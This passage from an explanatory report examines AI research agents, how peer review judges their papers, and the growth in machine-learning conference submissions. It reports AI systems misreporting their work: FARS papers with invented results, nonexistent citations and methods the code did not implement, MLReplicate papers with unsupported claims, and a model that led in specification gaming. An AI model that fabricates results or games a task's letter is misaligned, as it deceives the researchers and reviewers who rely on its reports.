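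One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had not worked. Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. *Nature* published results from the improved system in March 2026, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news story.

The workshop accepted one of the AI Scientist's three papers, a real but modest achievement. It accepted 70% of all submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. People also chose the most promising ideas and drafts at each stage, though they did not edit them. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year.

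Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a stricter test in 2025, when ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted one of its papers for the main proceedings. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the conference's reviewers. These steps matter because a good reply to reviewers can decide a borderline case.

How much should one acceptance change a reader's opinion of a system? That depends on how many papers the developer submitted. Suppose that each paper from a strong system has a 30% chance of acceptance and each paper from a weak one has a 5% chance. If a developer submits a single paper and it gets in, the odds that the system is strong rise by a factor of

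0.30 / 0.05 = 6.

Now suppose the developer submits 20 papers and announces only that at least one was accepted. A strong system will almost always get at least one acceptance, but a weak one will do so with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The announcement therefore raises the odds that the system is strong by a factor of only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. If the developer had disclosed all 20 results, and 6 of them were acceptances, the factor would have been about 650. The failures contain most of the information, and a developer who wants to impress investors has a strong incentive to leave them out.

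Sakana AI reported all three of its results and submitted to no other venue, but the drafts that people discarded before submission are harder to account for. An accepted paper may still be wrong, because reviewers are not expected to check every detail. The conference might also have decided differently with other reviewers.

### A system that kept its failures

The company Analemma avoided this kind of selection by publishing everything its system wrote. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 417-hour run that produced 166 complete papers and cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. People supplied nine broad starting topics, such as continual learning, and the system chose its own questions. More than half of its papers were outside those topics.

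Volunteers, mostly PhD students, wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. They used ICLR's scale, on which 6 out of 10 is the threshold for acceptance, but with rules that favoured FARS. Reviewers could not mark a paper down for being short, and a well-designed test that disproved its hypothesis counted as a full contribution. The average paper scored 3.23. Reviewers rated presentation higher than soundness or contribution, and in 93% of reviews they criticised the experiments, most often for covering too few datasets or settings.

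The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool available to the agents in the shadow evaluations, gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, much higher than the human reviewers did. But it gave only 1.8% of them a 6 or above, compared with 11.4% for the human reviewers. Its scores separated the papers less, so it is a poor guide to which ones deserve to be read.

Even the 11.4% is probably too high. No reviewer gave any paper more than a 6, so a paper could reach the threshold only if all its reviewers gave it a 6. Sixes made up 17.7% of reviews. If reviewers had assigned them at random, the chance of qualifying would have been 17.7% for a paper with one review, 3.1% with two, and 0.6% with three. Of the 16 papers that qualified, 14 had a single review. Only 2 of the 95 papers with more than one review qualified, about as many as random scoring would have produced, so few if any of the papers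 had a quality that several reviewers independently recognised.

Reviewers could also inspect the code and logs behind each paper. They flagged research integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, including invented results, citations to papers that do not exist, and methods that the code did not carry out. The reviewers chose which papers to review and were not an independent conference committee. Two of them had helped build FARS, which makes the low scores easier to believe, since a developer's bias would normally raise them.

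AI and human judges have differed in a similar way over the work of other systems. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) converted eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 into written specifications, including each paper's hypotheses, metrics and main findings, and gave them to six automated research systems. Of the 48 attempts, 3 produced nothing and 8 produced papers of fewer than three pages. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the other 37. People with experience in machine learning reviewed those 10, and 59% of their reviews reported invented or unsupported claims.

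These systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now far behind the leading models, so the failure rate is out of date. The disagreement between judges may persist with newer models. Automated and human reviewers agreed fairly well about which papers were sound and made a significant contribution, but only weakly on the overall rating. Ten papers are too few to establish either pattern, especially since the automated reviewers had already approved all ten. The cheapest system did better with human reviewers than one that read 38 times as much text, so spending more on a badly designed system did not help.

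### Why the same model succeeded elsewhere

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the two papers that the original authors rejected in the shadow evaluations. It also did the coding and experiments for ScientistTwo, the Google system whose papers human reviewers rated about level with accepted ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira put the two results side by side and conclude that a reported limit describes a model together with the software around it. They add that the tasks also differed, as did the independence of the evaluators. There are at least three possible explanations for the gap, and FARS helps to separate them:

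| Experiment | Score to raise | Software around the model | Human judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | None | General-purpose | Authors of the original papers | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| FARS | None set in advance | Purpose-built | Volunteer reviewers | 3.23 out of 10 |
| ScientistTwo | Taken from a published paper | Purpose-built | Nine experienced reviewers | 3.0 out of 5, where 3 means equal to an accepted paper |

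The main reason ScientistTwo did better is probably that it was given a score to improve. A score lets an agent find out within an hour whether an idea works, drop it if it doesn't, and try the next one. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at this step because they had no reliable way to tell a bad idea from a good idea badly tested. ScientistTwo also started with a question that reviewers had already considered worth a paper. FARS had purpose-built software but no such help, and most of its papers fell well below the bar. FARS is imperfect evidence, since it ran in early 2026 and probably used older models.

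Agents still lack new ideas even when they have a score to improve. At Nokia Bell Labs, agents tried to improve a system that finds the right technical report for a fault in a telephone network. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) reports that the agents' best system put a correct document first for 34.3% of queries. An earlier combination of models designed by people managed 25.1%. The company's best system, also designed by people, managed 38.0%. It combines several models, creates extra training data and re-orders the search results. The agents did none of these things, even when their instructions described them. When they chose their own approach, they adjusted standard settings such as the learning rate. The agents took ten weeks and the people ten months, so a company might reasonably accept the slightly worse system. Prime Intellect,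 an AI company, found something similar when it had models compete on a fixed score without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose and ran experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

The software around the model also matters. ScientistTwo tests and drops ideas in a fixed cycle, so backtracking does not depend on the model's judgement. This cycle supplies several of the habits that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked. Huxiu reports that some experts think tighter control of this kind would solve part of the problem. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their own set-up, with little success. Their repeat in Codex also used general-purpose software, so it does not show how a system built for research would have done on their questions. Such a system could easily enforce a page limit or spend the whole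 budget, but it is less obvious how it would detect that a dataset is too artificial to answer the question.

Some of the difference also comes from the judges. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which would accept 72% of ScientistTwo's papers, also recommended accepting early drafts from the shadow evaluations, whose final versions the experts rejected. Its approval is therefore weak evidence for ScientistTwo. The nine human reviewers are better evidence, but they may have known each problem less well than someone who had spent months on it, and they judged only successful runs. An original author may be too harsh, especially towards an approach they had considered and abandoned.

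None of these experiments varied the three factors one at a time. A useful next step would be to adapt ScientistTwo to work without a score, give it the two questions from the shadow evaluations and ask the original authors to grade the results. If the grades stayed at 1 and 2, the software would be unlikely to explain the gap, but the missing score or the severity of the judges still could. To separate those two, independent reviewers could grade the same papers without knowing who or what wrote them. If they also rejected the papers, the missing score would be the best remaining explanation.

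### Is the gap growing or closing?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the shadow evaluations, wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) with Rishi Bommasani. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that a program can check and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, incremental papers will keep losing value as evidence of skill, while the ability to frame and pursue an open question will stay scarce.

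Gusev and Bernal Neira interpret the same record differently, arguing that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, and that later models do much better when researchers repeat the tests. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real scientific work, the two models that failed the shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, score 10% and 22%. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%.

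Some models have already overcome one of the limits that Kirgis and colleagues cited. They found that leading models, including Opus 4.8, could not get better at a complicated board game even after 30 attempts with a notebook for lessons learned, and they saw this as related to the agents' failure to rethink an approach. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. In a contest to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while the newer Fable model introduced new ideas, according to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. As the title says, Fable also led in specification gaming, satisfying the letter of a task while missing its purpose.

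However, all of these improvements came on tasks with a fixed score, where both readings predict improvement, so they can't settle the disagreement. The same is true of the open problems that agents have solved in mathematics, where a program can often check the proof. To show that the gap is growing, Kapoor and colleagues would need open-ended tests repeated over time, and the shadow evaluations so far cover models from a single period. The other side has a little evidence of improvement on open-ended work. Yamada and colleagues found that their AI reviewer rated the AI Scientist's papers higher when the underlying model was newer, but AI reviewers have been unreliable judges of such papers.

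Models released in the autumn still did poorly on the tests closest to open-ended work. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on 25 research challenges in which agents had 12 hours and had to design their own experiments and metrics. All five models fell below the target. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Missing a target doesn't show whether models are improving, because a model could double its score and still miss it.

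Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations on more papers with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Higher grades from the original authors would be the clearest sign that the gap is closing. A doctorate takes several years, while the limits in Gusev and Bernal Neira's examples lasted months. A student who chooses an open question because agents cannot answer it today therefore risks agents answering it before the doctorate is finished.

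## What conference records show about the growth in submissions

Submissions to machine-learning conferences grew quickly for years before AI agents could do research, and the growth became much faster between 2025 and 2026. The conferences' records therefore only partly support attributing the growth to AI systems, which can now write a complete paper for a few thousand dollars or less.

### The counts

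The main track of NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 15,671 in 2024, a rise of about 13% a year. In 2025 NeurIPS received 21,575, which was 38% more than the year before. ICLR's submissions rose by 60% in the same year, and ICML's doubled a year later:

| Conference | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,671 | 21,575 | | |
| ICML | 9,653 | 12,107 | 24,661 | |
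| ICLR | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 | about 40,500 |

Most of these figures come from the organisers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) collected the NeurIPS and ICLR numbers for 2024 and 2025 from the conferences' fact sheets and reports, and ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026) published their own for 2026. The earlier ICML numbers come from Paper Copilot, an unofficial tracker, in its *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* and *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. ICLR 2027 took submissions in September 2026, and its figure is a count of papers with reviews. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) counted 40,559, and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) counted 40,458.

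Submissions to AAAI, a conference that covers all of artificial intelligence, also doubled in a year. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors in 2026. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers accepted to that conference's main track, up from 5,290 a year earlier. If reviewers accepted about the same share as in 2025, NeurIPS received roughly 32,000 submissions.

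The word "submission" can mean an abstract, a complete paper or a paper that passed the first checks. The definition makes little difference for ICLR 2026, for which ICLR counts 19,525 valid papers and Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics* gives 19,814 in all. For ICLR 2027, however, a table that circulated in October, which Hiemstra (2026) reposted on Mastodon, lists 55,972 submissions, about 15,000 more than received reviews. Abstracts were due a week before papers, so some authors may have registered an abstract and never finished the paper. Organisers may also have rejected some papers without full review, which is called desk rejection. Growth from 2026 to 2027 is 187% if measured from 19,525 to 55,972, but 108% if only reviewed papers are counted in both years.

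Each NeurIPS track also counts separately. The datasets and benchmarks track received another 1,995 submissions in 2025, which the table leaves out.

Acceptance rates also depend on which submissions are counted. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, which was 27.4% of valid submissions but 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers before a decision, many of them presumably after seeing poor reviews.

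### How rejected papers fill the next conference

Many of the papers in these counts are not new. Suppose that authors write 5,000 new papers for each round of conferences, that reviewers accept a quarter of what they receive, and that authors send every rejected paper to the next round. Reviewers see 5,000 papers in the first round and reject 3,750. They see 8,750 in the second round and about 11,560 in the third. The pool P stops growing when the papers entering it equal the papers leaving it:

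P = N + r(1 − a)P, so P = N / (1 − r(1 − a)),

where N is the number of new papers per round, a is the acceptance rate, and r is the share of rejected papers that authors resubmit. With N = 5,000, a = 0.25 and r = 1, the pool settles at 20,000. Reviewers then accept 5,000 papers a round, as many as authors write, and an average paper goes through review four times. The pool reaches 90% of its final size after eight rounds, which takes less than three years if authors can submit to three conferences a year.

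The result depends heavily on how many authors give up:

| Share of rejected papers that authors resubmit | Papers per round once the pool settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 |
| 50% | 8,000 |
| 80% | 12,500 |
| 100% | 20,000 |

If the share of rejected papers that are resubmitted rises from 50% to 80%, reviewers eventually have 56% more work, even if researchers write no additional papers. AI tools could cause such a rise by making it easier to rewrite a rejected paper or run an experiment that a reviewer asked for. Stricter reviewing also adds to the load. If reviewers accept only 20% of submissions and authors resubmit every rejected paper, the pool of submissions settles at 25,000, though the conferences still eventually accept every paper.

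If conferences accept a fixed number of papers and authors write more than that, the pool of papers awaiting acceptance keeps growing. With 5,000 places and 6,000 new papers a round, it grows by 1,000 every round. The chairs of NeurIPS 2025 said that space played a negligible role in their decisions, so a constant acceptance rate describes that conference better than a fixed number of places.

Conferences leave many papers for authors to resubmit elsewhere. ICLR 2026 ended with 14,170 valid submissions it had not accepted. If authors had sent them all to ICML, which closed for submissions in late January, they would have made up 57% of the papers there. The true share must be lower, since some authors gave up or went elsewhere, but a conference can still receive many submissions without many new ideas.

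*Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research community of language models to separate the effect of resubmission from that of growth in the number of researchers. After ten simulated years, the community made 193 submissions a year in the baseline, 364 when its population grew, and 489 when authors could resubmit but the population stayed the same. Population growth left the reviewing load almost unchanged, at about two reviews per active reviewer, because the newcomers reviewed too. Resubmission raised the load to 6.6 reviews because resubmitted papers need new reviews without adding reviewers. The exact numbers mean little because the community is tiny and its members are not people, but the mechanism is the same as in the formula.

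The formula also shows that resubmission alone cannot explain the growth. Resubmission makes total submissions a multiple of the number of new papers, but at a constant acceptance rate that total eventually levels off. It keeps growing only if authors write more new papers each year or become steadily less willing to give up on rejected ones.

### New authors and publication requirements

More people are writing papers, and many of them are new to the field. ICLR reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions, or about 3,900 papers, had no author on the programme committee, its pool of reviewers. Even those that reached full review were accepted at about half the usual rate.

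Papers with no author on the committee do not account for most of the growth. ICLR received about 7,900 more submissions in 2026 than in 2025. Even if it had received no such papers in 2025, they would explain only half of the increase. The rest came from papers with at least one author on the committee, so established groups were also submitting more.

The number of ICLR reviewers appears to have stayed about level while submissions rose by 68%. The conference listed 18,325 reviewers in 2025, and 18,054 people wrote reviews in 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some people on the 2025 list may not have written reviews.

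Publication requirements push r in the formula towards 1, because a doctoral student who needs a paper at a top conference to graduate, as at the Technion, has to resubmit after a rejection or write something else. Lowering a conference's official ranking may also be slow to reduce the number of papers it receives. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Chinese researchers did not submit less to IJCAI, another general AI conference, after it dropped to a lower category in China's main ranking of computer science venues. This is weak evidence, because it covers one conference in one year and submissions are rising everywhere.

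### How much of the text AI writes

The most detailed measurement comes from the NeurIPS position-paper track, a small part of the conference for papers that argue a point of view. In 2026 the track required people to write the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Its chairs then ran the submissions through an AI-text detector from Pangram. NeurIPS (2026) reports that 273 of 969 submissions, or 28.2%, scored 100%.

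The detector cuts a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags the window if the probability exceeds 0.75. The score is the share of the paper that falls in flagged windows, so a paper can score 100% even if AI did not write every word. If AI wrote only the second half of a 6,000-word paper, the score would be about 50%. If AI wrote the same amount but its sentences alternated with human ones throughout, the score would be 100%, provided the detector flagged such mixtures.

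The window size therefore has a large effect on the result:

| Window size | Submissions scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words (default) | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 12.7% | 2.2% |

The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. Smaller windows locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less text to work with, so it misses more. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, all ten scored 100% with the default windows. With 100-word windows the average was 91% and none reached 100%, and with 50-word windows the average was 62%. The chairs chose 100-word windows and lower thresholds as a compromise.

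The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, not all of which were among the 273. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had authors with other suspicious submissions, such as several single-author papers. The other 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. For 123 more papers, the chairs asked authors to show, through the document's version history, that they had developed the content themselves.

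False alarms probably explain few of the high scores. Audits put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one false alarm among the 969 papers. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, scored 50% or more. The evidence that the detector does not flag permitted uses is weaker. The chairs tested proofreading, copy-editing and translation on ten passages and got no false alarms, but a detector that flagged a quarter of such passages would have a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. Detectors also cannot determine who came up with a paper's ideas, since a researcher might dictate an original argument to a chatbot or put a chatbot's argument into their own words.

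Position papers are unusually easy to generate because they need no experiments. In a sample of 996 submissions to the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, only 2.1% scored 100% for AI writing. But 43.7% scored at least 50%, up from 5.6% in 2025, so AI writing had spread quickly there too.

*Science or Slop?* (2026) reports that the ICLR submissions with the highest share of AI text were mostly rejected and rarely appeared on arXiv, the site where researchers post preprints. The NeurIPS chairs note that Pangram classed only about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. AI writing therefore adds more to the submissions reviewers read than to the published literature.

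Some signs of careless AI use can be found without a detector. ICLR searched its 2026 submissions for references to publications that do not exist. Its software raised many false alarms, such as over translated titles, so at least three people checked a flagged paper before the chairs rejected it. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with unfinished results or notes admitting that the numbers were invented. One describes its values as "simulated placeholder results". Shah warns that such notes do not prove AI was involved, and 20 papers out of 40,000 do not show how common the practice is.

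ICLR also requires authors to describe their AI use in a section of every 2027 submission. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) sampled these sections and found uses ranging from polishing grammar to writing experimental code. Such statements can reveal uses that leave no trace in the prose, but the 22 rejections at NeurIPS show why organisers cannot rely on them alone.

### Whether AI makes researchers write more papers

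The main evidence that researchers use AI to write more papers, rather than the same number more quickly, is *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025). It compared researchers' preprint output before and after the first preprint in which a detector found signs of AI writing. Afterwards, output was about 36% higher on arXiv, 53% higher on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% higher on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences.

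These figures alone do not show that AI caused the increase. People who write more papers have more chances to trigger a detector. If each paper has a 10% chance of being flagged, someone who writes two papers has a 19% chance of being counted as an AI user, and someone who writes six has a 47% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect.

Comparing each researcher's output before and after they start using AI avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose a researcher writes an average of one paper a year, at random times, and a study dates the start of AI use from the first flagged paper. The year that begins with that paper contains, on average, that paper and one more. Output appears to double because the study starts counting when a paper comes out. Leaving out the flagged paper would fix this. Researchers may also turn to AI when they already have several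 results to write up, or when they join a larger group, which is harder to rule out. A trial that randomly gave some researchers access to AI tools would settle the question.

AI may also save less time than it seems to. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

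Even if AI use caused the entire 36% increase, the effect is too small to explain the recent growth. If every machine-learning researcher began using AI and wrote 36% more papers, submissions would rise by the same percentage, but ICLR's more than doubled in one year. However, the preprints in the analysis date from 2024 or earlier, before agents could run experiments and write a full paper, so current tools may have a larger effect.

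### How much of the growth AI can explain

According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, ICLR received 490 submissions in 2017 and 7,262 in the 2024 round, whose papers were due in autumn 2023. That is growth of 47% a year, almost all of it before language models could help much with research. If growth had continued at that rate, ICLR 2027 would have received about 23,000 papers instead of 40,500. By this rough estimate, about 43% of its submissions are in excess of the old trend.

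The estimate of the excess depends on the assumed growth rate. ICLR submissions grew by 68% between 2025 and 2026, and *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* treats 2026 as still in line with earlier growth and 2027 as the outlier. If 68% had become the normal rate, ICLR would have received about 33,000 papers in 2027, and the excess would be 19%.

AI writing is the most obvious explanation for this excess, but other causes contributed. More than 18,000 papers submitted to ICML 2026 were not accepted, and many of them could be resubmitted by September. The success of AI products also attracts people and money to the field, which raises submissions even from authors who write without AI. On the other hand, AI tools may have contributed to growth before 2027, and the new limits on authors probably kept the 2027 total down.

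Preprint counts suggest a smaller effect than conference counts do. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites an analysis by Contaldi, who found a break in arXiv's growth in the winter of 2025 to 2026, but not in its AI categories. If AI had suddenly made machine-learning researchers far more productive, the break should have appeared there too. The two records are compatible if much of the growth in conference submissions comes from resubmissions, or from AI-written papers that are never posted as preprints. The most heavily AI-written submissions rarely appear on arXiv, which fits the second explanation.

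### Limits on submitting

Organisers have responded mainly by capping the number of papers each author can submit. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, allows 25, and ICLR allows 20. The caps affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026. The ICLR chairs said they would have preferred a lower cap but feared harming junior researchers, who cannot control how many papers their group leader co-authors. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) proposes a quota designed for papers with several authors.

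ICLR's one-paper limit for new authors could remove more. About 40% of the 2026 submissions without a qualified reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, had authors who submitted several such papers. Since each author may still submit one, the limit would have removed less than 8% that year. The chairs expected many more of these papers in 2027, so the limit may have prevented more than that, but submissions still doubled. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) concludes that such limits do little to reduce the load and mostly block new authors. The limits also tempt newcomers to add an established researcher's name to a paper that person did not work on, a risk the ICLR chairs acknowledge.

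Other rules make authors share the reviewing. According to 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese news report, each ICLR submission must have a qualified author who agrees to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors qualifies. Anyone on three or more submissions must review at least six. But ICLR 2026 used almost four reviews per submission, so three from each would not be enough. An author with 20 papers could meet the personal requirement with six reviews, while those papers would need nearly 80. ICML requires authors with four or more submissions to serve as reviewers or in another role, and its chairs may reject all of an author's papers if that author neglects the duty. NeurIPS rejected 11 papers in 2025 because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

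Submission fees are rarer. IJCAI 2026 charged $100 per submission, but waived the fee for papers whose authors had no other submission. The fee is a small deterrent to anyone using an autonomous research system, since it adds about 3% to the $3,765 average cost of a paper from Google's ScientistTwo.

arXiv does not peer-review papers, but it has become stricter too. Since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed them. arXiv also plans to ban authors for a year over unchecked AI-generated content, according to a headline in Feedbagel's *ICML Addresses AI Challenges to Peer Review Integrity and LLM Policy Violations*, a news digest.

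None of the conference rules limits how often authors may resubmit a paper, although the formula suggests that such a limit would have the largest effect. The European Research Council, which funds research across the sciences, has tightened its resubmission restrictions after a surge in applications. If conferences allowed each rejected paper one more attempt, reviewers in the example with 5,000 new papers a round would see 8,750 papers instead of 20,000. But only 44% of papers would ever be accepted, and a student who needed an accepted paper to graduate would have two attempts with each paper instead of unlimited attempts.

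## How well peer review sorts papers, and what AI has done to it

An accepted paper is a useful credential only if reviewers accept good papers more often than weak ones. A hiring committee that counts papers relies on the judgement of three or four reviewers per paper, who have more to read each year and can now hand the reading to a language model. NeurIPS has twice tested reviewers' judgement in the most direct way, by having two groups decide on the same papers.

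### Two committees, one set of papers

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two committees that worked independently. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. The conference repeated this consistency experiment in 2021 with about a tenth of its submissions, 882 papers. This time the committees disagreed on 23%, as Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary?*

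The full counts appear in Huang (2026), *The Review Lottery*. One committee accepted 206 of the 882 papers and the other accepted 195, but only 99 papers were on both lists. For every 100 papers, that works out as follows, next to what two committees with the same acceptance rates would do if they chose at random:

| Outcome per 100 papers | 2021 experiment | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 11 | 5 |
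| Only one committee accepts | 23 | 35 |
| Both committees reject | 66 | 60 |

Each committee accepted 22 or 23 of every 100 papers, and the other committee accepted only about half of those. So if NeurIPS had repeated its review process with new reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The decisions were still far from random. The committees agreed on twice as many acceptances as they would have by chance, and disagreed on about a third fewer papers. The 23% disagreement rate is slightly too low, because it counts 118 withdrawn papers on which the committees could not disagree. Without those papers the rate is 26.6%.

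Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. A simple model shows why. In 2021 the average scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.586. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with that correlation, and each committee accepts the papers it scores highest:

| Share each committee accepts | Accepted papers that the other committee also accepts | The same, if committees choose at random |
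|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 25% | 53% | 25% |
| 10% | 38% | 10% |

The middle row is close to what happened in 2021. Under a 10% limit, most accepted authors would owe their place partly to which reviewers they got, which makes strict selection less fair to individual authors. Acceptance would still give employers stronger evidence of quality than acceptance at a conference that takes half of its papers, because 38% is nearly four times the 10% expected by chance, while 70% is less than one and a half times the 50% expected by chance.

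### What one acceptance is evidence of

In the 2021 counts, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee had rejected. An employer learns something from a single acceptance, but not much.

Several acceptances are better evidence than one, because luck averages out. Suppose two students each submit six papers, each paper once. Each of the first student's papers has a 49% chance of acceptance, and each of the second's has a 15% chance. The first student has a 64% chance of at least three acceptances, and the second has a 5% chance. Three acceptances make a researcher competitive for some academic posts.

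Resubmission undoes much of this. If both students can submit each paper up to three times, the second student's chance of three acceptances rises from 5% to 43%. The example exaggerates the effect, since some papers would fail however often they were submitted. But many authors do keep resubmitting, which gives them more chances of acceptance, and a list of publications does not show how many attempts they made.

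Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best ones. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) traced the 2014 submissions. They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with somewhat more citations. They also estimated that half of the variation in scores was subjective, meaning that it came from individual reviewers rather than from anything they agreed on.

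The two committees' agreement on rejections is weaker support for this view than it looks. In 2021, when one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it 85% of the time, but random choice would have produced about 77% because conferences reject most papers. The citation evidence is also limited, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation is hard to find in a narrow range. Fashionable topics and famous authors also attract more citations. Still, the reviewers' scores don't help an employer compare two candidates with accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the field should put less weight on papers at top conferences when assessing individual researchers.

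### Whether reviewing has become noisier

No conference has repeated the experiment since 2021, when NeurIPS received fewer than half as many papers as it did in 2025. Huang, an independent researcher, instead used public records from ICLR, which cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025. Huang's model treats each score as a mixture of the paper's quality, on which reviewers agree, and noise from the individual reviewer. Quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. When Huang simulated two committees for each paper, they disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years.

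With two reviewers per committee, the simulated disagreement rose by about 0.6 percentage points a year. About two thirds of that rise occurred because authors now withdraw far more papers after seeing poor reviews, which changed the mix of papers that reached a decision.

This is only modest reassurance. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 experiment, using four reviewers per committee, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, compared with 26.6% between the real committees. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 25.7%. But a version with reviewers about twice as noisy fitted the 2021 result equally well, so the test could easily miss a decline in review quality. The ICLR scores were also recorded after reviewers had read one another's comments, which makes them look more consistent than they were. And the data stop before the 2026 and 2027 rounds,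 when submissions grew fastest.

More reviewers would reduce the noise, but only slowly. If one reviewer's score has a correlation of ρ with another's, the average scores of two committees of k reviewers have a correlation of

r = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Huang calculates that the 2021 result implies a ρ of about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers. The formula then gives 0.41 for committees of two, 0.59 for four, 0.74 for eight and 0.85 for sixteen. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews in 2026, so going from four reviewers to eight would have required about 76,000 more.

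During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that runs the review process, and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR froze the discussion, restored all scores to what they had been before authors replied, and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended. The organisers found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years, though this doesn't show that the new area chairs chose the right papers.

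### Reviews written by AI

In November 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated and that more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector. The version used for reviews, EditLens, sorts text into five classes, from fully human to fully AI-generated. As a control, Emi ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it put none of them in the fully AI-generated class.

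That control does not cover reviewers who write their own review and ask a chatbot to improve the English, which ICLR allowed. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on this case in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, had language models polish them, and had models write other reviews of the same papers from scratch. Pangram's detector caught 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the unpolished human ones, but it labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI.

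How much could this change the 21%? Take the extreme case in which everyone who wrote their own review also had it polished. The true share x of AI-written reviews would then satisfy

0.983x + 0.031(1 − x) = 0.21,

so x is about 19%. Polishing alone therefore can't explain much of the estimate, unless real reviewers use looser prompts than the researchers did. They may well do so. Saha and colleagues found that when a reviewer uploads the paper along with the draft, the model tends to add points of its own, and the detector flags the result more often. Another doubtful group consists of reviewers who gave a chatbot a few criticisms and let it write them up. Such a review contains a person's judgement in a machine's words, and Saha and colleagues suspect that the 21% includes some of these.

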